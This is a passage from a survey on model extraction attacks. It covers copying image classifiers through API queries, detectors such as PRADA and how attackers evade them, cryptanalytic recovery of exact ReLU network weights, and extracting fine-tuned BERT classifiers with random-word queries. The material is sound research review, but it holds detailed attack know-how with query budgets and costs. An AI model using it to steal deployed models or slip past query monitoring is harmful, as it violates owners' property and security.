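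They concluded that the substitute's architecture has a limited effect, but the share of adversarial examples that transferred ranged from 43% to 76% across the nine architectures they tested.

A copy like this is of little use to an attacker who wants to stop paying for the API. *D-ADD* (2025), a defence for image classifiers, therefore treats the method as separate from theft of functionality, noting that the method's copies are much less accurate than those of other attacks.

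### Millions of unrelated photographs

Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2018), in *Copycat CNN*, aimed for accuracy and used far more queries. They sent the victim about 3.4 million public photographs, nearly all from ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use to train image models. They threw away the original labels and kept only the victim's top label for each picture. Their substitute was pretrained, meaning that it had already learned to recognise other images, and they fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the victim's answers. They compared this copy with others trained on a smaller set of images from the victim's own field:

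| Training data | Facial expressions | Objects | Crosswalks in satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's own data | 88.7% | 95.3% | 95.8% |
| Images from the field, correct labels | 82.5% | 82.1% | 92.8% |
| Images from the field, victim's labels | 83.4% | 90.0% | 94.9% |
| Public photographs, victim's labels | 83.0% | 94.0% | 95.0% |
| Both sets of images, victim's labels | 87.4% | 94.0% | 95.1% |

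Images with the victim's labels were more useful than the same images with correct labels, by nearly eight points for objects and about one point for facial expressions.

The public photographs were more relevant to some tasks than to others. The object classifier distinguished nine everyday classes such as dogs, ships and lorries, and ImageNet has many photographs of those. ImageNet has little that resembles a close-up of an angry or frightened face, and the copy of the expression classifier fell almost six points short of the victim until it also trained on faces. That copy also had the advantage of starting from a network pretrained to recognise faces.

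Correia-Silva and colleagues also copied Microsoft's Emotion API. Labelling all 3.4 million photographs cost $342.07 and took almost four days. They reported that the copy achieved 97.3% of the API's performance, but the API was right only 35.1% of the time on their test, where guessing among seven expressions would give about 14%. With accuracy this low, the copy could score close to the API while often giving different answers. A cheaper attack used 65,660 images of faces, which cost $6.57 to label, and produced a slightly better copy, with 35.4% accuracy.

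### Knockoff Nets

Orekondy and colleagues reduced the number of queries to tens of thousands and tried harder tasks. They trained four victims, each a ResNet-34, a standard image network with 34 layers, pretrained on ImageNet. The attacker knows nothing about the victim's architecture, its training data or even what its classes mean, but receives all the confidence values. To build the transfer set, the attacker draws images from a large public collection and records the victim's probabilities for each. The substitute also starts from ImageNet pretraining, and learns by minimising

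$$-\sum_k V_k(x) \log S_k(x),$$

where $V_k$ and $S_k$ are the probabilities that victim and substitute give to class $k$.

With 60,000 images from ImageNet, Orekondy and colleagues obtained these accuracies, shown with the fraction of the victim's accuracy in brackets:

| Victim's task | Victim | Classes also in ImageNet | Copy, random queries | Copy, guided queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 78.8% | 42% | 75.4% (0.96) | 76.2% (0.97) |
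| 200 bird species | 76.5% | 1% | 68.0% (0.89) | 69.7% (0.91) |
| 67 indoor scenes | 74.9% | 15% | 66.5% (0.89) | 69.9% (0.93) |
| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 58.1% | 0% | 47.7% (0.82) | 44.6% (0.77) |

The bird result is the most striking, because the public images included almost none of the 200 species. The victim model can only classify images as bird species, so its outputs for these images often make no sense to a person. They still reveal which shapes and colours the model associates with each species, much as Hinton and colleagues' student network learned about threes from a teacher's outputs on other digits.

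The 82% figure for eye disease overstates how well the copy did. The test set had equal numbers of each grade, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The copy with random queries recovered about 73% of the victim's advantage over chance.

For the guided queries, Orekondy and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which adjusts choices according to a reward. They grouped the public images by their existing labels and arranged the groups in a tree, with specific categories under broader ones. The attacker picks a group $z$ with probability $\pi(z)$, queries some of its images, and computes a reward $r$. The group's preference score $H(z)$ then changes by

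$$\alpha\,(r - \bar r)\,(1 - \pi(z)),$$

where $\bar r$ is the recent average reward and $\alpha$ a step size that shrinks each time the attacker picks the group. A group that earns more than average therefore comes up more often. The reward can combine three things: how confident the victim is, how varied its answers have been, and how badly the substitute predicts them. Favouring images that leave the victim uncertain, a common tactic when people do the labelling, worked poorly, because those tended to be images with no bearing on its task.

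Guidance helped most when the public collection included the victim's own training images. The copy of the bird classifier then needed 10,000 guided queries to reach the accuracy that took 60,000 random ones. Without those images the gains were small, and guidance sometimes made the copy of the eye disease classifier worse. The victim assigned high confidence to its prediction for every image it received, so its confidence was not a useful signal.

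Withholding information from the attacker had a moderate effect. On the 256-object task, the copy reached 76% to 84% of its otherwise attainable accuracy when the classifier returned only the top label, 91% when it returned the two highest probabilities, and 99% when it returned all probabilities rounded to two decimals. Rounding can prevent an attacker from solving exactly for the parameters, but it hardly affects one who is only fitting a similar function.

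The final test was on a commercial API that reports facial characteristics. The API returned nothing for pictures without a face, so Orekondy and colleagues had to relax their own conditions and query it with photographs of celebrities or with faces cropped from a general collection. Their copies reached 0.76 to 0.82 of the API's accuracy. The queries cost $30, which would cover 15,000 to 30,000 images at the usual prices of $1 to $2 per thousand. The true labels were not available, so they used the API's own annotations as a starting point for the test labels and screened them by hand. The result therefore partly measures agreement with the API.

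Knockoff Nets became a standard benchmark. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still uses it as one of two test attacks.

### Choosing among unlabelled images

The guided version of Knockoff Nets needs labelled public images. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, looked for a method that worked within a fixed query budget without such labels or knowledge of the victim's field. The published version, *ActiveThief* (2020), selects queries from a pool of 120,000 unlabelled ImageNet images. After a random first batch, the attacker trains a substitute, applies it to the rest of the pool, and uses its outputs to choose the next batch.

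Pal and colleagues compared several rules for choosing which images to query. One selects the images the substitute is least certain about. Another, K-center, selects images whose predicted probabilities are farthest from those of the images already queried, which keeps the batch varied. A third uses DeepFool, an algorithm that estimates the smallest change to an image that would alter a model's answer, to find images close to the substitute's decision boundary. The attacker can also combine the last two by shortlisting images near the boundary and then picking a varied subset.

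They measured agreement with the victim on its own test set, using only top labels and a substitute with the victim's architecture:

| Queries | Digits | Ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 chosen at random | 97.36% | 76.82% | 83.84% |
| 30,000 by the combined rule | 98.18% | 78.36% | 86.71% |
| All 120,000 images | 98.54% | 84.99% | 93.68% |
| 100,000 images of random noise | 20.56% | 10.62% | 45.53% |

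Choosing queries cleverly raised agreement by one to three percentage points, which fits the claim in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* that an attacker's data matters more than skill in choosing from it. Access to probabilities helped much more, raising agreement with 10,000 queries from 64.20% to 77.29% on the objects and from 72.71% to 86.90% on the traffic signs. That is about as much as tripling the number of label-only queries.

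### How closely the queries must resemble the training data

All of these attacks require the attacker to have a surrogate dataset of natural images. The images must be varied enough to produce the victim's full range of outputs, so that the substitute is trained on examples of each. They do not have to come from the victim's training data, or even belong to its classes.

Noise fails this last condition. When Pal and colleagues queried the victim with noise, it rarely predicted many of its labels, so the substitute never learned to recognise those classes. A narrow collection of real photographs has the same problem to a lesser degree. The substitute agreed with the victim consistently less often when they replaced ImageNet with the less varied CIFAR-10 images. By contrast, when Orekondy and colleagues compared two large collections, the fraction of the victim's accuracy that the copy recovered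 differed by at most 0.04.

An attack still needs fewer queries and produces a more accurate copy when the attacker's images closely resemble the victim's training data, as the facial-expression copies showed. This resemblance matters most for images that look unlike ordinary photographs, such as retinal scans. Some attackers generate their own queries instead of assuming they have similar images, but this takes millions of queries, compared with thousands for Knockoff Nets, according to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023).

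### Were the conditions too favourable?

Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, asked whether Knockoff Nets would threaten a real service. They repeated the attack on five victim models, using 100,000 ImageNet pictures, and largely confirmed that it works. The copies reached 97% of the victim's accuracy on the 256 object categories and on traffic signs, 93% on CIFAR-10, 91% on birds and 75% on eye disease.

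Atli and colleagues object to the attack's assumptions that the attacker has a good pretrained model, unlimited natural images, and access to an API that returns every probability. In the main experiments, the victim and the copy also shared an architecture. Atli and colleagues found that the attack became less effective when the architectures differed, when the victim returned only labels, and when the queries were less varied. *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) summarises their result on architecture more precisely, reporting that the attack still worked well with different architectures provided that both models were pretrained.

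Overlap between the public images and the victim's classes can't fully explain the successes. ImageNet includes 42% of the 256 object categories but none of the traffic-sign classes, yet the traffic-sign copy was as good, relative to its victim, as the object copy. Pretraining is not strictly necessary either. ActiveThief trained its small image models from scratch, and they reached 93.68% agreement on traffic signs, although it used small images and the victim's own architecture.

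Atli and colleagues found that an attack using images from the same distribution as the training data did better than the original attack. They also considered an attacker with such images more realistic. For example, someone who wants to copy a bird classifier can usually find pictures of birds. They therefore did not conclude that deep models were safe.

### Pretrained models that everyone can download

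Since then, powerful pretrained models have become freely available, so it is now reasonable to assume that the attacker has one. Owners can also build the victim classifier by adapting a foundation model, a large model pretrained on a very broad dataset. Raj and Varma (2024) studied such victims in *Examining the Threat Landscape*, comparing four ResNets with three vision transformers, a newer and often larger type of image network. The transformers had been pretrained on 14 million images and the ResNets on 1.2 million. In the main experiment, the owner trained only the final layer of each model. The attacker did the same with the largest transformer, ViT-L/16, using 5,000 random ImageNet images labeled with the victim's top prediction, and set aside a tenth of them for tuning.

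| Victim's task | Agreement, ResNet-18 victim | Agreement, ViT-L/16 victim |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.20% | 94.28% |
| 67 indoor scenes | 40.22% | 60.52% |
| 256 kinds of object | 46.23% | 62.94% |

Raj and Varma suggest that the foundation model already largely separates the classes, so the attacker has little to learn beyond the final layer. The 2016 attacks show that copying this layer could take few queries. If the attacker knew exactly which public model the owner had used, and the API returned precise probabilities, the final layer would be a softmax model over known features. ViT-L/16 computes 1,024 features, so about 1,025 suitable queries would be enough to solve for everything that affects the output.

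The CIFAR-10 comparison overstates the effect, however. The transformer victim was 97.61% accurate and its copy 94.53%. Two models with those accuracies must agree on at least 92.1% of the images, even if neither learned from the other. The ResNet-18 victim was only 80.74% accurate, so a copy could disagree with it on far more images. Its copy was more accurate, at 82.97%, so some of the copy's ability must have come from its own pretraining.

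The comparison is fairer for victims whose owner retrained every layer. A ResNet-34 and the smallest transformer have about the same number of parameters, and on CIFAR-10 their copies agreed with them almost equally often, 93.96% and 94.01% of the time. On the harder tasks, the transformer's copy still agreed more often than the ResNet-34's, with 55.97% against 41.42% for indoor scenes and 62.25% against 52.78% for the 256 object categories. A larger ResNet's copy reached 61.67% on objects, nearly matching the transformer's.

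The evidence that a foundation model helps the attacker is clearer. With the same number of queries to a transformer trained on indoor scenes, a ResNet-34 copy reached 25.44% agreement with the victim and a ViT-L/16 copy reached 46.79%. Atli and colleagues were right that much of the attack's success comes from pretraining, but anyone can now download a suitable pretrained model.

### Detecting the queries

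A model's owner can look for signs of an attack in the queries. *PRADA* (2018) measures the distances between the inputs that a client sends and checks whether they follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Papernot's method produces thousands of identical distances, which don't fit this distribution. Every new digit image differs from an earlier one by 0.1 in each of its 784 pixels, so the distance between them is always $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$ unless some pixels hit the limits of black or white.

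ActiveThief evaded this test by sending ordinary photographs. It used the substitute model to choose which photographs to send but did not alter them, so the distances between queries looked natural.

Atli and colleagues therefore looked at the content of the queries instead of their spacing. They trained a second classifier to distinguish images like the victim's training data from other images, using 90,000 ImageNet pictures as examples of the other images, and used it to filter queries to the API. It caught up to 99% of the attack queries. A bird-recognition service could reasonably reject pictures of furniture, but a service that accepts all kinds of images can't filter queries this way. Attackers can also adapt by collecting images from the victim's field. Atli and colleagues acknowledge that neither their filter nor the other existing detectors work against an attacker whose queries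 come from the same distribution as the training data.

### Giving misleading answers

Other defences let the queries through and make the answers less useful. Adaptive misinformation estimates how unfamiliar an input is and mixes the true answer with a wrong one accordingly:

$$y' = (1 - a(x))\,V(x) + a(x)\,M(x).$$

Here $M$ is a model that the owner has trained to give wrong answers, and $a(x)$ rises from near 0 for familiar inputs to near 1 for unfamiliar ones. Customers with ordinary requests get almost unchanged answers, while an attacker who sends random photographs gets mostly wrong ones. Like the filter, this defense is weak against an attacker whose images look familiar, because the answers to those images are almost unchanged. It also misleads honest customers whose images are unusual.

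Prediction poisoning targets the attacker's training process. When a substitute trains on an answer $y$, it changes its weights $w$ according to the gradient

$$g(y) = -\sum_k y_k \nabla_w \log S_k(x).$$

The owner looks for an altered answer $y'$ for which $g(y')$ points as far away from $g(y)$ as possible, within a limit on how much the probabilities may change. The owner can't see the attacker's substitute, so they compute these gradients on a stand-in. If the altered answer must keep the same top label, so that customers still get the right classification, the attacker can ignore the probabilities and train on labels alone. This makes the attack less efficient but does not stop it. ActiveThief's results in the table above used no probabilities.

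### Proving that a model is a copy

An owner who cannot prevent theft may still be able to prove it afterwards with a watermark. Commonly, the owner trains the victim model to give secret, arbitrary labels to a set of unusual inputs. If a suspect model gives the same labels, it probably came from the victim. This works well against someone who steals the weight file, because the secret behaviour is stored in the weights. A substitute model learns only from the victim's answers to the attacker's queries, so it may never learn the watermark if no query resembles the secret inputs. Some later watermarks make the victim use the same internal features for secret and ordinary inputs, so that a copy is more likely to learn both.

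Dataset inference looks for traces of the owner's training data in a suspect model, so it needs no planted behaviour. Training examples usually lie farther from a classifier's decision boundaries than similar examples it has never seen, and a copy can inherit some of this pattern. The owner measures these distances in the suspect model for both the private training data and comparable new data, then tests whether the difference is statistically significant. A competitor's model trained independently on the same public images could show the same pattern, so the result is stronger evidence about which data was used than about copying. The test is most convincing when the owner's training data was private.

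## 2019 onward: recovering the exact weights of neural networks

A substitute that learns from a victim's answers almost always disagrees with it somewhere. Jagielski and colleagues tested how much of this disagreement comes from chance. Training starts from random weights and presents the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. They extracted a classifier of clothing pictures repeatedly, either copying the victim's random choices or making new ones, and measured fidelity:

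| Inputs | Same starting weights and order as the victim | Both different |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial examples | 73.6% | 67.1% |
| Random noise | 65.7% | 60.2% |

When both choices matched, the only remaining randomness came from how the graphics processor carried out its arithmetic, yet the copies still differed from the victim on 6.3% of test images.

This matters little to a thief, who only needs accuracy. Jagielski and colleagues also attacked an image classifier with 193 million parameters, trained on a billion Instagram pictures. The attacker had the ImageNet photographs without their labels and queried the classifier with a tenth of them, about 130,000. The best copy had the right class among its top five guesses 86.2% of the time, compared with 85.1% for a network of the same design trained on ImageNet's own labels. Both networks also learned from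 the remaining photographs by predicting how far each one had been rotated.

On smaller tasks, unlabelled images saved many more queries. A CIFAR-10 copy reached 88.0% accuracy with 250 queries when trained with MixMatch, a method that also trains a network on its own guesses. Without MixMatch, 4,000 queries gave 86.5%. The attacker in this test had the victim's own training images, which few real attackers would have. Even so, the 250-query copy agreed with the victim on only 88.8% of test images. To get closer to an exact copy, Jagielski and colleagues solved for the weights instead of training on the victim's answers.

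### What one neuron reveals

Their method works on networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and a bias, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's output is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that its slope stays constant until a ReLU switches on or off, then changes abruptly.

Take a network with one input and one hidden neuron:

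$$f(x) = 2\cdot\max(0,\,3x-6) + 1.$$

A network with a single ReLU neuron might compute $f(x) = 2\cdot\max(0,\,3x-6)+1$. An attacker who queries it at 0, 1, 3 and 4 gets 1, 1, 7 and 13. The first two points lie on a line with slope 0 and the last two on a line with slope 6. The lines meet at $x = 2$, so the neuron switches on there and raises the slope by 6. Queries cannot distinguish whether this 6 is 2 × 3 or 1 × 6, because $1\cdot\max(0,\,6x-12)+1$ is the same function. Exact extraction can therefore recover the weights only up to this kind of rescaling and the order of the neurons.

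With several inputs, the attacker can still recover the ratios between a neuron's weights. If the neuron computes $\max(0,\,3x_1 - x_2 - 6)$ and the next layer doubles it, crossing the kink changes the slope by 6 along $x_1$ and by −2 along $x_2$. Dividing one by the other gives −3, the ratio of the inner weights, whatever the outer weight is. In general, for inner weights $w_i$ and outer weight $v$,

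$$\frac{v\,w_i}{v\,w_k} = \frac{w_i}{w_k}.$$

The neuron's sum is zero at the kink. An input $x^*$ at which exactly one neuron's sum is zero is called a critical point. It satisfies $w\cdot x^* + b = 0$, so the bias is $b = -w\cdot x^*$.

The kink does not reveal on which side the neuron is active. For any $x$,

$$2\max(0,\,3x-6) = 2\max(0,\,6-3x) + 6x - 12,$$

so a neuron that switches on at 2 leaves the same kink as one that switches off there, and other neurons could supply the straight line $6x-12$. The attacker thus knows a neuron's weights only up to a factor that may be positive or negative. A positive factor is harmless, but a wrong sign makes the copied neuron active exactly where the original is silent.

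Slopes are even easier to get when a service explains its predictions with gradients, which show how strongly the output responds to each input feature. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) proved that an attacker with gradients can learn a ReLU network with one hidden layer. The number of queries needed does not depend on the number of input features, because each gradient gives the slope in every direction rather than just the output value an ordinary query returns.

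### Recovering one hidden layer

Jagielski and colleagues used ordinary queries that return logits as 64-bit numbers. The attacker draws a random straight line through the space of possible inputs. Each neuron in the hidden layer switches on or off once along this line, putting a kink in the output, if the line is long enough and not parallel to the neuron's boundary. To find a kink within an interval, the attacker measures the output's slope at both ends, calculates where straight lines extended from each end would meet, and queries that point. If the output differs from the value calculated there, the interval holds more than one kink and the attacker splits it.

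At each critical point, the attacker measures how the slope changes along every input feature to get the ratios between the neuron's weights. To find the sign of those weights, the attacker finds inputs that set one neuron's sum to +1 or −1 and leave all the others at zero. Only the input that activates the neuron changes the output, which reveals the sign. Such inputs exist because these networks had many more inputs than hidden neurons. Once the hidden layer is known, the attacker can recover the output layer by solving a set of linear equations.

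On classifiers of handwritten digits, the attack took about 12 queries per parameter. For a network with 12,500 parameters, about 150,000 queries produced a copy that matched the original on every test image. For one with 100,000 parameters, 1.2 million queries produced a copy that differed from the original on 2 of 10,000 test images. The attack never uses real pictures, so the task made no difference.

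About one slope measurement in 10,000 was wrong. A single wrong weight also corrupts the neuron's bias, which affects the output for every input. Jagielski and colleagues repaired the copies by keeping the recovered inner weights and training the biases and the output layer on the victim model's outputs. This raised one copy's fidelity from 80% to 99.75%. Adversarial examples made on the repaired copies fooled the victim models every time.

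### Peeling off one layer after another

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, extended the attack to deeper networks by treating the recovery of weights as code-breaking. A block cipher encrypts a message by alternating linear and non-linear steps, and an analyst can look for the secret key by comparing the outputs for slightly different inputs. A neural network also alternates linear and non-linear steps, but its designers aim for accuracy, not resistance to such analysis.

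In a deep network, a search along a line through input space finds critical points, where the output has a kink, from neurons in every layer. The attacker computes weight ratios at each critical point as if it came from a first-layer neuron. Points from the same first-layer neuron give the same ratios. Points from deeper neurons give ratios that look unrelated, because the set of active neurons in earlier layers changes from point to point. The attacker keeps the ratios that occur more than once.

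After recovering the first layer, including its signs, the attacker can compute its output for any input and treat the second layer as the first layer of a smaller network. However, the attacker can no longer choose that layer's inputs freely. On average, half of them are zero at any given point, and the attacker can't learn the weight on an input that is zero. Each critical point therefore gives only some of a neuron's weights, and the attacker has to combine these partial sets. Suppose one point gives the first three weights as (1, 2, −1) and another gives the second to fourth as (4, −2, 6). The second set is twice the first on the weights they share, so the attacker halves it and combines the two to get (1, 2, −1, 3). If no single factor fits the shared weights, the points belong to different neurons.

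Small errors in the recovered weights grow from layer to layer. An error of about one in a million in the first layer became one in ten thousand in the second, which can make the third impossible to recover. To prevent this, the attacker uses the rough copy to predict where a neuron's critical points should be, queries the victim to find the true ones nearby, and solves for the weights again. This reduced the relative error from about $2^{-15}$ to $2^{-35}$.

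| Inputs, hidden neurons per layer, outputs | Weights | Queries | Largest weight error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 371,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹² |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 228,000 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 66,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Recovering the largest network's weights took less than an hour, and the queries would have cost about $1,500 at Google's 2016 price. The earlier attack by Jagielski and colleagues needed fewer queries on the same design, but its largest error in any weight was about 0.29.

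The deeper networks in the table are tiny because finding the signs can take too much computation. If the layers narrow enough from one to the next, the attacker can find inputs that change one neuron alone, as before. Otherwise, the attacker tries every combination of signs in a layer and checks which one is consistent with the critical points of a neuron in the next layer. This takes few extra queries but $2^d$ attempts for $d$ neurons. A layer of 20 neurons needs about a million attempts, and a layer of 256 would need more than $10^{77}$.

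### Finding the signs faster

Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, removed this exhaustive search. In their main method, the neuron wiggle, the attacker starts at a critical point and changes the input slightly in two opposite directions, chosen to move the target neuron's sum much more than the other neurons' sums. The ReLU blocks the change on the inactive side, so the output usually changes more on the active side. Other neurons sometimes hide this difference, so the attacker repeats the test at about 200 points and combines the results. Separate methods based on linear equations handle the first layers and the last hidden layer.

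The computing time now grows polynomially, not exponentially, with the number of neurons. On a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, finding all 2,048 signs took 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. The network had about 1.2 million weights, but this experiment recovered only the signs. Canales-Martínez and colleagues relied on the 2020 method for the weights.

Later papers combined weight and sign recovery. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) ran a complete attack on networks with up to 100 neurons in two hidden layers. Recovering the weights, rather than the signs, took most of the running time. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) extended complete extraction to deeper networks, still using raw outputs.

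### Working from labels alone

When a service returns only a label, the attacker cannot see these kinks. A neuron may switch inside a region that the victim labels "dog" without changing the label. The attacker can see only the decision boundary, where the label changes.

In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) used the shape of that boundary. In a ReLU network, the boundary consists of flat pieces and bends wherever a neuron switches on or off. The attacker finds a point on the boundary by binary search, as Lowd and Meek did, then moves along the flat piece until it bends. With three inputs, the boundary is like a folded sheet of paper, and each bend is a crease. All of a first-layer neuron's creases lie in one plane, so two of them determine the plane and therefore the neuron's weights up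 to a scaling factor. For deeper neurons, the attacker first passes the creases through the layers already recovered, so that they line up in the same way.

To find the sign, the attacker walks along the boundary in both directions from a crease until a neuron in a later layer switches. The walk tends to be shorter on the side where the target neuron is active, because an active neuron passes its changes on to later layers. One crease can be weak evidence. If it gives the right sign 55% of the time, the attacker needs about 1,000 creases for 99% confidence.

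Chen and colleagues made the first attack of this kind earlier in 2024. Carlini and colleagues report that it needed exponential time and worked on networks with at most four hidden neurons. They tested the new attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 hidden neurons in four layers and 935,370 parameters. Recovering the weights up to sign took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine, and recovering the signs took an estimated 8.5 hours more.

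These times leave out much of the work. Carlini and colleagues computed the slopes from the network's actual weights instead of measuring them through queries. For each layer, they assumed the attacker had already recovered all earlier layers perfectly. They also did not count the weeks it would have taken to sort the creases by neuron. They called the result a proof of concept and left a complete attack using only queries to future work.

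### The dispute over running time

The claim that extraction takes polynomial time assumes that the attacker can find, with a reasonable number of queries, inputs at which each neuron switches on or off. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, tested this on 20-layer networks trained on images of digits and clothing. Some neurons were active for nearly every input, and others for almost none. The probability that the most extreme neurons would switch fell exponentially with depth.

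If a neuron is active with probability $p$, two random inputs put it in different states with probability $2p(1-p)$, and Ito and colleagues found creases for each neuron roughly in proportion to this probability. A neuron that is inactive for one input in a million changes state in about two pairs per million. Missing a neuron that is almost always off does little harm, but one that is almost always on affects all later layers. Leaving out such a neuron produced errors in the next layer that extra creases reduced only up to a point.

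Canales-Martínez and colleagues had found no always-active neurons in their trained networks, and Carlini and colleagues considered them rare. Those networks had eight and four hidden layers, respectively, so the results don't conflict. Ito and colleagues drew their inputs at random from a normal distribution, so their measurements show that random search fails in deep networks, but don't rule out a better search. Their remedy, cross-layer extraction, uses the creases of the next layer, which reflect the always-active neuron's contribution combined with those of the other neurons. The resulting copy gives the right output as long as the always-active neuron stays active.

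The signs were a second weak point. When *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) repeated the boundary walk on a network with layers of 64 neurons, it got some signs in the deep layers wrong. *Normal Alignment* (2026) proposes a more accurate vote that concentrates the remaining mistakes among the least certain neurons, so the attacker can correct them without trying every combination of signs.

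*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) replaced the boundary walk with a test that reuses creases the attacker already has. A neuron's weights affect how the boundary tilts only on the active side of a crease, so the attacker checks on which side the tilt varies more strongly with the neuron's weight direction. With 50 creases per neuron on a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, the test found 506 of 510 signs in layers two to five, compared with 337 for the boundary walk.

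They then extracted trained networks from labels alone, without inside information, which they believe nobody had done before. The victims had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, so at most 96 hidden neurons, far fewer than the 832 in the 2024 test. Each attack on a six-layer network collected 400,000 creases. The copies gave the same label as the victims on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs. These inputs were noise, so the figure does not measure how often the models agree on actual digits.

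### What the attacks still require

The fully connected networks in these experiments are poor image classifiers. The CIFAR-10 network of 832 neurons classified 52% of images correctly, while the best vision transformer reached 99.5%. Deeper layers remain hard to recover even for an attacker with more than query access. When Ito and colleagues ran the boundary walk with access to a network's internal values and 50 creases per neuron, it found 105 of 128 signs in the second layer but only 67 of 126 in the fifth, little better than guessing.

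The attacks also rely on the victim model computing with 64-bit precision and accepting any real numbers as input. An ordinary image service accepts pixels with only 256 levels, which is far too coarse to locate a kink to nine decimal places. The 2020 attack also fails if the owner adds noise to the outputs.

Newer attacks work on more types of neuron. The early ones needed activation functions with a sharp bend and could not handle smooth ones such as the sigmoid. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) attacks neurons that multiply negative sums by a learned slope, and can work from either probabilities or raw outputs. Asselineau and colleagues presented an attack on "non-linear activations" at the CRYPTO conference in August 2026. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) cites that attack and targets convolutional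 networks, the usual type for images, without assuming that the attacker knows the architecture.

Kurian and Aysu proposed a defence against this kind of parameter extraction that changes how the owner trains the network. They describe it as the first such defence. In November 2026, *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* presented an attack that defeats it.

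### Architecture and training settings

Most of these attacks require knowing the number of layers and neurons, which an attacker may have to infer first. Oh and colleagues (2018) trained many networks of known design, then trained another model to predict a network's design from its outputs on chosen queries. Wang and Gong (2018) recovered training settings, or hyperparameters, such as the strength of the penalty on large weights. Training ends where the penalty and the fit to the data balance, so an attacker who knows the weights and the training data can solve for the penalty's strength.

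Side channels can reveal both architecture and weights, but one attack that used a chip's electromagnetic emissions recovered weights less precisely than Jagielski and colleagues did with queries, with an average error of 0.0025 compared with 0.0000009. For large commercial models, attackers have so far recovered only pieces, such as one layer of a language model or the size of the image patches a vision-language model uses.

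## 2019 to 2022: text classifiers and translation systems

Attacks that recover exact weights adjust an input in tiny steps and measure how the output changes. Text doesn't allow such steps, because an attacker can only swap one word for another. Papernot's method of generating queries, which shifts every pixel slightly, therefore has no direct equivalent for sentences. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, tried a version that uses derivatives to choose replacement words and had little success.

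Attackers also had an advantage with text models, because they could start from the same public model as the owner. Google had released BERT, a network trained to fill in missing words in a large body of text. An owner could turn BERT into a classifier by adding a small network, often a single layer, and fine-tuning the whole model on labelled examples. An attacker who downloaded BERT then had to copy only what the fine-tuning had changed.

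Translation services return a sentence made up of many word choices instead of a single label, but they generally don't return the probabilities of those choices.

### Queries made of random words

Pal and colleagues had already copied small text classifiers using sentences from Wikipedia. Krishna and colleagues attacked fine-tuned versions of BERT-large, which has 24 layers, and found that nonsensical queries also worked. To copy a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative, they drew words at random from the 10,000 most common in a collection of Wikipedia articles. One query began "cent 1977, preparation (120 remote Program finance", and the victim model rated it 76.54% negative.

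Tasks with two inputs needed an extra rule for pairing them. In language inference, the model classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The victim almost never outputs "follows" for unrelated sentences, and usually does when one sentence is a shuffled version of the other. Krishna and colleagues therefore created the second sentence by copying the first and replacing three words, which produced a good mix of outputs. With Wikipedia sentences, the substitute reached 76.0% accuracy using this rule, compared with 52.0% using unrelated pairs and 56.1% using shuffled ones.

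For question answering, where the model picks the answer out of a paragraph, the attackers made each question from 5 to 15 words of the paragraph, adding a word such as "What" at the start and a question mark at the end. Without those two additions, the F1 score of a substitute model trained on random words fell from 79.1 to 71.0. F1 measures how much the words of the given and correct answers overlap, and a perfect match scores 100.

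They compared random words with real Wikipedia text at several query budgets, expressed as multiples of the number of examples the victim had trained on. The scores are F1 for question answering and percentage accuracy for the other tasks:

| Task and queries | Victim | 0.1 times | 1 time | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, random words | 93.1 | 75.9 | 90.1 | 90.1 |
| Sentiment, Wikipedia | 93.1 | 89.6 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
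| Inference, random words | 85.8 | 59.1 | 76.3 | 77.6 |
| Inference, Wikipedia | 85.8 | 68.0 | 77.8 | 79.3 |
| Question answering, random words | 90.6 | 60.6 | 79.1 | 85.8 |
| Question answering, Wikipedia | 90.6 | 72.4 | 86.1 | 89.4 |
| Yes-or-no questions, Wikipedia | 76.1 | 62.1 | 66.8 | 70.3 |

At Google's prices, sending as many queries as the victim had training examples would have cost an estimated $62, $388 and $115 for the first three tasks. Queries made of random words failed completely on yes-or-no questions. The Wikipedia result on those questions is also weaker than it looks, because always giving the more common answer would be right 62.1% of the time. With 50 times as many queries as training examples, at a cost of about $516, the substitute reached 72.7% accuracy.

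When the target models returned only the top label instead of probabilities, the substitutes trained on Wikipedia text lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on each of the three classification tasks. The Knockoff Nets copies of image classifiers had lost much more.

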